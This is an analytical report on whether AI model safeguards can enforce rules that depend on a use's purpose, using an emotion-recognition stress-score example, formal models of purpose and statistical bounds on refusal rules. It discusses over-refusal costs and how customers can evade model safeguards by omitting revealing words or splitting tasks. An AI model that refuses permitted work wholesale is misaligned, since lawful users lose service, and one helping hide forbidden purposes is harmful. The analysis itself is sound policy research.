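# Can safeguards built into an AI model enforce rules that depend on what each use is for?

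## Rules that depend on purpose, and the places where a safeguard can sit

Many rules about artificial intelligence (AI) are purpose-dependent obligations, which are duties or bans that apply or not depending on what a use is for, even when the output is the same. European Union law, for example, forbids employers from inferring workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The software and the recording may be identical in the banned and permitted cases.

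An AI model's developer is the company that trains it and supplies it to others. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the model for their own purposes. Most leading models are general-purpose models, which developers supply for no single task and deployers adapt to many. Model-level safeguards are constraints on behaviour that developers train into the model itself, so that it refuses certain kinds of request. System-level safeguards are controls around the model, such as a log, an access rule or a classifier (a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs). The usage policy backs up both kinds of safeguard with contract terms on what a customer may use the model for.

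A rule that the model could apply by itself would be easy to enforce, since the model processes every request. Rules that depend on purpose are harder for the model to apply because it receives the conversation but has no access to the user's plan.

### What triggers a rule

A rule about AI may apply because of the content of an output, the capability of the product, the effect on someone, or the purpose of the use.

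The ban on child sexual abuse material is the clearest example of a content rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit the material whether or not AI generated any part of it, and make no exception for good reasons. A person or a program needs little beyond the image itself to apply the rule.

Capability rules apply to a product based on what it can do, regardless of who buys it. Because capability is hard to measure, regulators often use the amount of computation that went into training as a stand-in, with a threshold such as 10^26 operations. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, agree that such thresholds are easy to check but argue that they track harm poorly. For example, a threshold can catch a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot trained with less computation. They would keep rules of this kind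 as a last resort for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons.

Effect rules apply only after a use has produced a result. If a hiring program rejects women at a much higher rate than men, the employer may be liable under discrimination law, regardless of intent.

Only a purpose rule can treat two identical outputs differently at the moment the model has to answer or refuse. Rules about content or capability can't separate them, because the outputs have the same content and customers of the same model have the same capability. An effect rule can separate them only later, once one output has hurt somebody and the other has not.

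Real statutes combine triggers based on content, purpose and capability. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems for "nudification", the making of realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The nudification ban depends on the content of the image, but also on consent, which the image does not show. As Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the ban covers systems whose intended purpose (the use the supplier specifies) is to make such material, and also systems whose design makes that a foreseeable and reproducible result. For child sexual abuse material, national law may allow a defence where the purpose is medical or scientific. Still, most of the relevant facts are in the image, so a safeguard in the product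 can do much to apply the rule.

### One stress score, three customers

Suppose a software firm builds a product on a general-purpose model that accepts audio. The product takes a recording of someone speaking and returns a stress score from 0 to 100. A call centre runs it on its agents' calls and puts the scores into their annual appraisals. An airline runs it on short recordings that pilots make before a flight, to find the ones too tired to fly. A clinic runs it on interviews with patients, to help a doctor diagnose depression. All three upload a recording and could get back the same score, such as 71.

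EU law treats the three 71s differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, apply the ban on emotion recognition at work to a call centre that tracks its employees' emotions by voice. *Prohibited practices*, a list from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the example. The airline is outside the ban because fatigue counts as a physical state, not an emotion. If the airline relied on stress itself, it would need the safety exception, which the Commission limits to stress that poses a specific danger, as it might in someone who operates dangerous machines. The clinic is also outside the ban, because the Commission excludes practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination. Medical device law may then apply, and much under that law depends on the manufacturer's intended use.

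Small changes in a use can change whether it is allowed. The same call centre may score its customers' voices, for example to help agents cope with angry callers. It may also score its agents for their own training, provided the results never reach the personnel department and cannot affect promotion. The Commission treats software for spotting burnout or depression at work as falling under the ban, so an employer cannot defend the scores as medical by saying they are for staff wellbeing.

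If the airline relies on the safety exception, the Commission's reading bars it from using the data for anything else, including performance reviews. The airline can lawfully use a pilot's 71 on Monday to keep him out of the cockpit, but the same 71 can become part of an unlawful use on Friday, when a manager opens the file during his appraisal. Nobody sends the model a new request on Friday, so even a model that judges requests well has nothing to judge.

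### Who is in a position to know

The makers of single-task systems usually know what their systems are for. The developer and customer often build such a system together, as Wang and colleagues describe, so both can foresee most of the harm it might do. General-purpose models reach their users through a longer chain. A developer trains the model, and an adapter may fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples. An integrator builds it into an application, a deployer puts the application into use, and a user types or uploads something.

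In the stress example, the parties further from the developer know more about the purpose but have less control over the model. The developer may know only that a software firm sends it audio. The software firm knows that one of its customers is a call centre, and the team leader who uploads the recordings knows about the appraisals.

Controls can sit at several points, each with different information to go on.

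| Where the control sits | Information available there | In the stress example |
|---|---|---|
| Training (model-level) | The current conversation and any files in it | A voice, and a request to rate its stress |
| Classifier | The same messages, screened by a separate program | The task is recognisable as reading emotion from a voice; the reason for it is not |
| Operator instructions (standing text that a deployer or integrator supplies to set the model's role) | The author's own description of the product | "You support a quality team", if the author chose to write that |
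| Monitoring | Patterns across many conversations on one account | Scores requested by employee number, every quarter |
| Account checks | The customer's identity and line of business | A registered call centre, airline or clinic |
| Place of deployment | The network, device or institution where the model runs | A clinic's patient record system |
| Contract | The customer's promise about its purposes | A promise not to score staff |

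None of these layers directly reveals what a use is for. Account checks can verify that a customer is an airline, but airlines also run call centres and employ doctors, so a verified airline could be any of the three customers. Operator instructions come closest to a statement of purpose, but a deployer who intends to break the rule can state a false one. Monitoring can reveal what a single conversation does not show, but it is the first layer a developer loses when a customer runs the model on its own machines. Constraints from training remain in the model on those machines until someone with access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) removes them through further training.

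OpenAI combines several layers of safeguards. Its terms forbid inferring a person's emotions at work or in education "except when necessary for medical or safety reasons", which is the same kind of purpose test as in the EU ban. OpenAI monitors for violations and can withdraw access. It grants some partners exceptions case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and it requires prior approval for businesses that pass direct access to its models on to third parties. Until November 2022 it also required customers to register their applications, but it then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Most customers no longer had to declare what they were building. OpenAI instead inferred it from their traffic, and kept advance review for a narrower set of cases.

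### What it means to enforce a rule

People use the word "enforce" to mean at least four things: preventing a use, detecting it, deterring it (usually with a penalty), and leaving evidence, which means keeping records that someone could later use to prove what the use was for.

Prevention is the most demanding approach, because the purpose has to be settled before the output exists. A model could keep stress scores out of the call centre's appraisals by refusing to rate stress in anyone's voice, but then the airline would lose its check on tired pilots and the clinic would lose its diagnostic aid. Wang and colleagues would reserve technical barriers mainly for catastrophic or irreversible harms, where a later remedy comes too late. A bad appraisal is neither catastrophic nor irreversible, since the employer can withdraw it and a court may be able to make the employer do so.

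Detection and proof can happen later, when more facts are known. They can also apply to the manager who opens the pilot's file on Friday, which a refusal by the model cannot. The Commission suggests that an employer who relies on the medical or safety exception could prepare evidence by obtaining a written, reasoned expert opinion on the specific use. With that document and a log of who opened which scores, an inspector could compare the declared purpose with the actual one. The log alone would be much weaker evidence because it would not include the declared purpose.

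The EU ban on nudification apps shows how wide the gap can be between requiring safeguards and stopping the banned use, even for a rule that depends mostly on content. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of the safeguards that suppliers must now build in. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Yet nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

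One day is far too short to judge whether the fines deter anyone. But the count suggests a limit on built-in safeguards: somebody has to want to build them, and the people running a site whose whole business is the forbidden use do not. Against such a site, the law has only detection and penalties, which need an authority that acts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision of the Act's prohibitions highly fragmented and decentralised.

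### Whether the model can comply, and whether the developer must answer

People can easily confuse whether a model can carry out a purpose-dependent rule with whether the model's developer should be held responsible when a deployer breaks that rule. The two questions can have different answers.

A company can be responsible for harm that its product had no means of preventing. Wang and colleagues note that in product liability, everyone in the chain of sale may be liable to the injured person, and the court leaves them to settle who finally pays. Telephone makers, however, are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone, largely because companies are usually liable only for harm they could foresee. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, but Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape liability. Only a few companies supply the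 models on which others build, and those companies can still control what they release.

The nudification ban takes a middle course. As Radel-Cormann describes it, the ban covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate measures to prevent the forbidden images and to correct known misuse. It therefore treats a supplier with such measures differently from one without them, even if a determined user gets a forbidden image out of both products.

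An older doctrine on component parts fits the stress example better. The supplier of a part is liable for harm if the part itself is defective, if building it into the larger product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it in. Wang and colleagues doubt that courts can apply this neatly to AI, because fine-tuning changes the part, and nobody can then separate it cleanly from the finished product. The third condition is still useful. One developer might only sell access to a model that accepts audio, while a competitor's engineers help the call centre design its appraisal dashboard. Both models receive the same recording and the same request, with nothing about appraisals, but the competitor's engineers know what the scores are for.

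## What it means for an action to be for a purpose, and what an observer can establish

Enforcing a rule about what stress scores are for requires a definition of "for". The most careful answer comes from research on medical privacy. Under HIPAA, the main US law on health records, hospital staff who lack a patient's authorisation may use the record only for listed purposes, such as treatment and billing. Computer scientists had designed several schemes to enforce such rules by software, but each began with a list, drawn up by intuition, of which actions serve which purposes. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) tried to define what it means for an action to be for a purpose, which the earlier schemes had taken for granted.

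### Actions as parts of plans

On this account, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose, whether or not it succeeds. A doctor who orders a test to help diagnose a patient is acting for the purpose of diagnosis even if the test turns out to be useless.

Their main example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice, which uses a new technique to find bone damage in X-rays. He X-rays a patient and sends the record to his practice. He says he needed a diagnosis, but he also earns money from the referral, so the hospital's auditor looks into it.

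Whether the referral served the diagnosis depends on the circumstances. If the X-ray already showed the problem, the physician could have reached the same diagnosis without the referral. Tschantz and colleagues call such a step redundant and say it is not for the purpose. They don't require a step to be necessary, however. A physician who could either consult a specialist or order an MRI scan doesn't need the scan, but if he orders it, the scan is still for diagnosis. Their test is to remove one step, leave the rest of the sequence unchanged, and check whether the remaining steps achieve the purpose less well.

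To make this exact they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of:

- a set of states, which are the situations the person can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function t, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function r(s, a), which measures how well action a in state s satisfies the purpose;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a later reward worth less than the same reward now.

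In the model, only the reward function depends on the purpose. Treatment and profit, for example, are two different reward functions for the same hospital. Because the reward is a number, the model can also represent purposes such as marketing, which are never fully achieved.

A strategy σ assigns an action to every state. Its value from state s is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

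V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ · Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) · V(σ, s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value from any state. Someone who plans only for treatment follows a strategy that is optimal under the treatment reward.

An optimal strategy can include idle steps, because an action that earns no reward and comes after the last reward does not lower the strategy's value. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add a Stop action, which earns no reward and permanently ends the sequence. They then discard any optimal strategy if another optimal strategy does the same things but stops sooner in at least one case and later in none. The remaining optimal strategies are non-redundant.

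### The X-ray worked through

In the model, the X-ray is clear with probability 0.9, and the physician can diagnose at once. With probability 0.1 it is unclear, and he must send it to his practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis has a reward of 12, and everything else has a reward of 0. The model does not fix γ, so this example uses 0.9.

When the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis has a value of 12, while sending the record first delays the reward and reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. A physician who plans for treatment therefore never sends a clear X-ray. When the X-ray is unclear, he sends it, because sending has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and stopping has a value of 0. Sending the record after the diagnosis would not change the value, but the non-redundancy condition rules it out.

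Suppose the hospital's log shows a clear X-ray, a referral and then a diagnosis. No strategy for treatment produces that sequence, so the auditor can conclude that the physician broke the rule. Now suppose the log shows an unclear X-ray, a referral and then a diagnosis. This sequence is consistent with treatment. But the auditor can also model a physician who cares only about money, using a reward of 9 for each referral and nothing for anything else, and that physician would have referred this patient too. The physician therefore has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

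They add that the honest physician's whole strategy would also maximize profit. That can't be right on their own numbers, because a physician who wanted the money would also refer the patients with clear X-rays, earning 9 for each. An observer couldn't tell the two physicians apart from one file with an unclear X-ray, but could from a hundred files, since the honest physician refers about ten patients and the other refers them all.

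### What an auditor can prove

Purpose rules come in two forms. An only-for rule permits an action only for listed purposes. HIPAA does this, as does the EU ban on emotion recognition at work, which makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. A not-for rule forbids an action for one purpose without restricting others, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of its customers' emails for marketing.

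For either form, the auditor lists everything a person planning for the named purpose might have done, then checks whether the logged behaviour is on the list.

| Rule | The named purpose could not explain the log | The named purpose could explain the log |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation | No conclusion |
| Not for profit | Compliance | No conclusion |

An auditor can thus rule out a purpose but never confirm one. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed a rule to act only for a certain purpose, because in any realistic setting some other purpose would have led to the same actions. They advise auditors to concentrate on logs of actions that make sense as a way to profit but not as a way to treat a patient.

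This doesn't trouble them much, because if everything in the log fits treatment, the physician is at worst doing the right things for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable in a hospital, where the log covers most of what happens to the patient. It is less reassuring for an AI model's log, because the model's part ends when it outputs the stress score, before the call centre writes its appraisals.

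*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, a follow-up by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, gives two definitions of compliance with a purpose restriction. In its example, an advertising network has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another the reverse, and a third scores 7 with both. A network that ignores gender shows the third, but so does one that takes a kickback for showing it. Under the "cognitive" definition, the network complies only if it chose the advertisement without using gender. Under the "behaviorist" definition, it complies if its actions match those of a network that chose that way. An auditor can check only the behaviour, though some auditors can also compel the person to explain the purpose and then test whether the explanation fits the actions. A model can request the same explanation from a customer, but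 it can't compel a true answer.

### Testing the definition on people

Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), tested whether ordinary people use "purpose" in this sense. They kept 187 of 207 completed online surveys, dropping people who had missed simple questions about the text. Participants read that a hospital shares records with outside specialists only for the purpose of treating the patient. They judged four versions of a story in which a case worker shares a record. The case worker's sole goal was either treatment or cost-cutting, and the specialist either succeeded or failed.

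| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded? | Said the worker obeyed the rule | Said the worker broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | 97% | 2% |
| Treatment | No | 95% | 4% |
| Cost-cutting | Yes | 24% | 71% |
| Cost-cutting | No | 17% | 79% |

In the survey reported in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012), the goal affected people's answers far more than the result did. This supports the planning account over the rival view that an action is for whatever it achieves. But the survey's stories stated the goal outright, which Tschantz, Datta and Wing concede may have led people to think in terms of plans. The survey is evidence about what the word "purpose" means, but it doesn't show whether anyone can work out an unstated goal. One answer from a ten-person pilot hints at the difficulty. The participant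 knew that the goal was to cut costs but still judged that the worker had shared the record for treatment, since merely sending records to a specialist would not save the hospital money. This participant set aside the stated goal and reasoned from the action, as an auditor must.

The model also assumes that people plan perfectly. An honest physician who orders a pointless referral through poor judgement will therefore look like a violator, and someone who pursues profit ineptly may go undetected under a not-for rule. The auditor must also model everything the physician could have done instead, which takes a lot of work even for one hospital department.

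### Mixed purposes

People often act for several purposes at once, and the account has difficulty with such cases. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would rather drive, which is cheaper, but he has time to drive to only one city, so he flies to both. The conference pays for travel only if it is for the lecture.

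One way to find the purpose of the Washington flight is to remove each possible purpose in turn and ask whether the traveler would still have flown. Without the business meeting he would have driven to Washington, which suggests that the flight was for the meeting, though his employer would probably disagree. By this test, each flight serves both events, and the conference might owe him the fare to New York. The paper does not resolve the puzzle.

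They do better when the purposes come one after the other. Suppose Yahoo renames its games site because the new name is easier to market, then emails its users, including children, to warn them of the change. Yahoo had promised not to contact children for marketing. On the paper's account, it kept the promise because it sent the emails for customer service, even though a marketing decision had made them necessary.

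A call centre may score its agents for training and then, months later, decide to use the stored scores in appraisals. Or it may want both from the start, in which case the same request serves a permitted purpose, training, and a forbidden one, appraisal. The call centre could then truthfully say that the scores are for training without mentioning the appraisals.

Hospitals can avoid some of these puzzles by writing a different rule. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that many hospitals would forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. This rule blocks some useful referrals, but an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's motives. In the 2012 paper, they use their model to derive a similar rule for shared medical records. At a large hospital, a physician has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a typical patient. For reading that patient's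 record to be the better choice, it would have to improve treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying the general literature would. The hospital can therefore tell physicians not to open a record unless they have reason to expect to see the patient.

### The limits of run-time monitors

A safeguard inside a model has to decide during the conversation, which is harder than judging afterwards, as an auditor does. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a program can enforce by watching another program run, step by step, and stopping it just before it breaks the policy.

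He proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. Once a partial run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties. "Send no message after reading a file" is one, and to enforce it the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file yet.

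A single run of a system cannot show whether it obeyed a ban on leaking information, because whether a secret x leaks into an output y depends on what y would have been if x had been different. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general theory of policies that concern whole sets of runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts requirements about information flow, knowledge and robustness among these policies.

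A single observed run doesn't determine purpose either, because a strategy assigns an action to every state and a run shows only what the person did in the states that came up. The file on the unclear X-ray doesn't show what the physician would have done with a clear one. More runs would show more of the strategy, but other parts of the plan may lie outside the system. The call centre's appraisals, for example, never pass through the model, so no run the monitor could watch would include them.

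Later researchers proved that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also insert or suppress steps. A model can similarly ask a question or give a partial answer. But a monitor with these powers still needs a source of information about the user's plan.

Schneider points out that when a monitor cannot enforce a policy, it can always enforce a stricter one, but this also stops harmless runs. A model that refuses to rate stress in anybody's voice is enforcing a stricter policy of this kind.

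Another approach is to define purpose as something a monitor can observe. De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise (2015), in *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies*, equate a purpose with a declared workflow. In their example, a job agency may use a student's records "for job hunting", which means that an employee interviews the student, the student decides whether to release exam results, and a different employee then searches for jobs. A monitor can enforce this as the work proceeds, but it takes a lot of computing. At each request the monitor must check that some set of authorised people could still finish the workflow, and that problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it quickly in general) even with a single rule that two tasks need different people. The larger problem is that this definition of purpose only requires people to follow the workflow, so an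 employee who completes every step and then sells the exam results has still complied.

Recent work on AI agents, models that act through software tools, makes the same trade. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) bases security decisions partly on the purpose for which someone deployed an agent. For example, a security agent may analyse a malicious prompt, while a travel-planning agent should not follow it. This keeps an agent within its declared purpose, whether or not the declaration was honest. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each user request into a short-lived certificate that limits which tools the agent may use. The paper concedes that the certificate does not prove what anyone later does with the data.

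### A floor under the error rate

The auditor's problem can also be stated statistically, and this shows a limit on every refusal rule. Let P0 be the distribution of transcripts from users with permitted purposes, and P1 the distribution from users with forbidden purposes. A refusal rule refuses a set R of transcripts. Its false-refusal rate, P0(R), is the share of permitted uses it refuses. Its miss rate, 1 − P1(R), is the share of forbidden uses it allows.

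The total variation distance, TV(P0, P1), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then:

P0(R) + (1 − P1(R)) = 1 − (P1(R) − P0(R))

≥ 1 − TV(P0, P1), because no set R can have a gap larger than TV.

A rule that sometimes refuses at random is an average of such sets, so it can't beat the bound either.

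Suppose, for illustration, that TV is 0.3. The two error rates then add up to at least 0.7. A developer willing to refuse 10% of permitted uses would still miss at least 60% of forbidden ones, and one willing to refuse only 2% would miss at least 68%. TV could be 0.3 in the stress example if three in ten call centres mentioned appraisals in their requests and everything else in the transcripts were the same for all customers. The best rule would then be to refuse requests that mention appraisals, which would turn away no permitted uses and miss 70% of forbidden ones.

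The derivation does not depend on how capable the model is. Better training can bring a model closer to the floor, and how close current models come has to be measured, but the floor depends on what users reveal. It may also rise once users know the rule. Call centres that learn which word leads to a refusal will leave it out, and P1 will then move towards P0.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even a detector that comes close to separating the two groups can raise mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. In another illustrative example, 100 of 100,000 deployments have a forbidden purpose, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones. The detector flags 95 forbidden deployments and 1,998 permitted ones, so about 4.5% of its 2,093 flags are correct.

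That detector is very good. Its error rates add up to 0.07, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.93. If TV were 0.3 and the detector still wrongly flagged 2% of permitted deployments, it could catch at most 32 of the 100 forbidden ones, and about 1.6% of its flags would be right.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes this argument about software that looks for network break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. The same is true of the detector above. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag only about one permitted deployment in 1,050 while still catching 95 of the forbidden ones.

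How often a flag is right depends on the share of forbidden uses as much as on the detector. If the developer screened only accounts that ask for stress scores by employee number, perhaps one in ten would have a forbidden purpose. Among 100,000 such accounts, the same detector would flag 9,500 forbidden uses and 1,800 permitted ones, so 84% of its flags would be right. The tolerable error rate also depends on what happens after a flag. If the model refuses every flagged use, it denies service to 1,998 lawful customers in the original case to stop 95 unlawful ones. If the developer's staff only ask the customer a question, the same error rate may be tolerable.

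### What would loosen the bound

The floor applies to a rule that sees only the transcript. Further information can't reduce TV, and it may raise it a good deal.

Longer histories are the simplest example. Suppose again that three in ten forbidden requests mention appraisals, and that the requests on an account are independent. The chance that five requests from a forbidden account all leave appraisals out is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so TV for histories of five requests is about 0.83. Independence is a generous assumption, because a call centre that has decided never to mention appraisals will leave them out of all five requests. Histories help most when the forbidden purpose changes what people do, as with the physician who refers every patient, and less when it changes only what they say.

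Tool access can reveal a later step of the plan. An agent that both produces and files the score has information about where it goes, which may be a training folder or the personnel system. The agent would still not detect a copy that somebody makes afterwards.

Verified identity adds a fact that the user can't simply type in. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that the AI agents it studied had no reliable way to tell their owners from strangers. The agents' instructions named an owner, but the agents could not check whether someone claiming to be that owner was telling the truth, and the claim was easy to fake. The study notes that whether an action is permissible often depends on who is acting and for whom. A verified clinic, for example, is much less likely than an unknown customer to be scoring call-centre staff.

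None of this helps when somebody later finds a second use for a score, as the airline manager does with the pilot's score. Even a complete record of the original request fits the permitted purpose, because that was the purpose at the time.

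## How well a model can judge purpose from what it is told

If a customer sends only a recording and the words "rate the stress in this voice", no model can determine whether the request comes from a call centre or a clinic. But customers often also describe their product, upload files and give reasons for asking. The developer then has to decide how much of this information the model should treat as true, and what the model should do when the purpose stays unclear.

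### The case against relying on the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot leave decisions about misuse to the model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a use counts as misuse depends on its context.
2. A person who deploys a model can withhold that context from it.
3. Without the context, the model lacks information it needs for a correct decision.
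4. Defences against misuse must therefore sit mainly outside the model.

A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that writes the email never receives either. Only a model that refused to write any emails would be certain to refuse every phishing email. Similarly, even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help spread disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing himself.

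Narayanan and Kapoor also mention students who cheat on homework, since the model isn't told whether a question is part of an assignment. This example is closer to the stress scores than phishing is, because nobody is planning a crime, the request is ordinary, and the rule it breaks belongs to an institution that the model has no information about.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Some content is a problem whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they think developers should train models to refuse to produce it. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised and repeats is another exception. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew that exception after a reader objected that the model has no information about who has consented. A model can refuse those images only by refusing all intimate images. They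 still consider that refusal worthwhile, because losing the permitted images matters far less than losing all emails.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two traditions of safety assessment. Engineers who assess a self-driving car look at the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter. Researchers who assess a general-purpose model typically look at what it might do in any application, such as explain how to make a bomb. The second kind of assessment can't establish whether a call centre will use stress scores in staff appraisals, because that depends on the particular customer.

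### Controls that are worth having although they fail

Cullen O'Keefe replied within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), which agrees with much of the essay but rejects its blanket claim. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, and that it takes skill to work out which belongs where. Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted that training models to behave well is not useless, so the disagreement is about how much to rely on the model for safety.

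One way to settle it for a particular rule is to compare costs. Suppose a refusal rule stops a share d of the n₁ forbidden uses, each of which would do harm H. It also wrongly refuses a share f of the n₀ permitted uses, each worth V to somebody. The rule is worth having if

d · n₁ · H > f · n₀ · V.

This condition can hold even when d is well below 1. In the previous section's example, three in ten call centres with a forbidden purpose mention appraisals in their requests. A model that refuses those requests has d = 0.3 and f = 0, so the rule is worth having even though it misses most of the forbidden uses. A blanket refusal has d = 1 and f = 1, so whether it is worth having depends on how n₁ · H compares with n₀ · V. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a blanket refusal for nude images and reject one for emails.

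The share d should count only the uses that the rule prevents. A refusal prevents nothing if the call centre deletes the word "appraisal" and tries again, or takes its recordings to another supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that what matters when releasing a model is the extra risk compared with the tools people already have.

Developers can also combine imperfect controls. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes three layers of control, which act on the training data, the learning process and the running system. The paper's goal is absolute prohibition, but it says each layer often falls short of this, partly because the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Layers help most when they fail on different cases. Two layers that each miss half the forbidden uses would together miss a quarter if their failures were independent.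 But if a trained model and a classifier both read the same messages, they will both miss the call centre that doesn't mention appraisals. A second layer needs a different source of information, such as an account check, to catch purposes that customers don't disclose.

### What longer histories and tools have changed

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in March 2024, most models had access to little more than the current conversation. Some now have access to much of a customer's work. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI describes agents that run all the time, each with its own computer, and work across any apps the customer connects.

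However much a model remembers, whether a use breaks a purpose-dependent rule still depends on context, by definition. A deployer can still withhold that context, but now has to give up some of the agent's help to do so. A manager who wants an agent to write appraisals from start to finish has to let it see what it is writing. To keep the purpose hidden, the manager must do the last step without the agent.

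Hiding the purpose of stress scores takes little effort, because a number between 0 and 100 is easy to copy into a spreadsheet, and a short script could do it for thousands of employees. It would take more effort if the model had to work inside the forbidden activity for days, reading its files and reacting to events. Even then, anyone who divides a task into harmless-looking parts can hide its purpose from a model that is given only one of them.

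The claim that the model lacks the information it needs therefore now holds only when the customer withholds the context, and many customers have no reason to. The essay's main examples involve adversaries, but much purpose-dependent law applies to ordinary businesses, some of which have never heard of it. A call-centre manager who doesn't know about the EU ban may well write "score our agents for their annual appraisals" at the top of the operator instructions. A model that reads this can decline and explain why. Some managers will then drop the plan. Others will delete the sentence, and the argument about withheld context applies only to them.

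Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reviewing whole accounts after the event, when an investigator can read hundreds of queries instead of one and may have the resulting attack as evidence of what they were for. They judged that real-time assessment by AI was "no match for patient human analysis". That gap is narrower now that a model or a monitoring program can also read hundreds of queries. But the model still has to answer before any harm has happened, so it can't use the harm as evidence. In the stress example, the best evidence of purpose is a finished appraisal with a score in it, which doesn't exist yet when the model answers.

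### What OpenAI tells its models about stated purposes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should treat the people who write to them, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody can override them. Below them, in descending order, are OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of the customer who builds on the model, those of the end user, and guidelines that even a hint in the conversation can override. OpenAI calls the customer a "developer"; this report uses "integrator" or "deployer". Text from a tool or inside a quotation has no authority unless an instruction with higher authority grants it some.

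This ranking determines whose instruction the model follows, but not whose account of the facts is true. Operator instructions that begin "You assist clinicians at a hospital" outrank anything the user types, but they are no better evidence that the hospital exists than a user's claim would be. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, saying that when a customer connects through its programming interface, the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user separate from the customer, or how its messages relate to what such a user sees or does. The company adds that model behaviour alone cannot remove every risk.

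OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because models now take more consequential actions and so must understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions don't cover, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new section, "consider context carefully", explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the section also covers context from tools, and repeats OpenAI's warning that the models in use do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

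In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Three of the changes he describes relate to purpose.

The introduction to the root rules now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". When a law depends on purpose, a model can follow this rule only as far as it can identify the purpose.

The guidance on context is also mainly meant to help the user. The model should use what it knows about a person to adjust its answer, without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it regards as a threat to people's control over their own affairs. That passage is about respecting the user's wishes, not catching lies, but it still weighs against any scheme in which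 the model overrules a customer's stated purpose on a hunch.

Under another addition, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. A user can't make an action harmless just by calling it an exercise.

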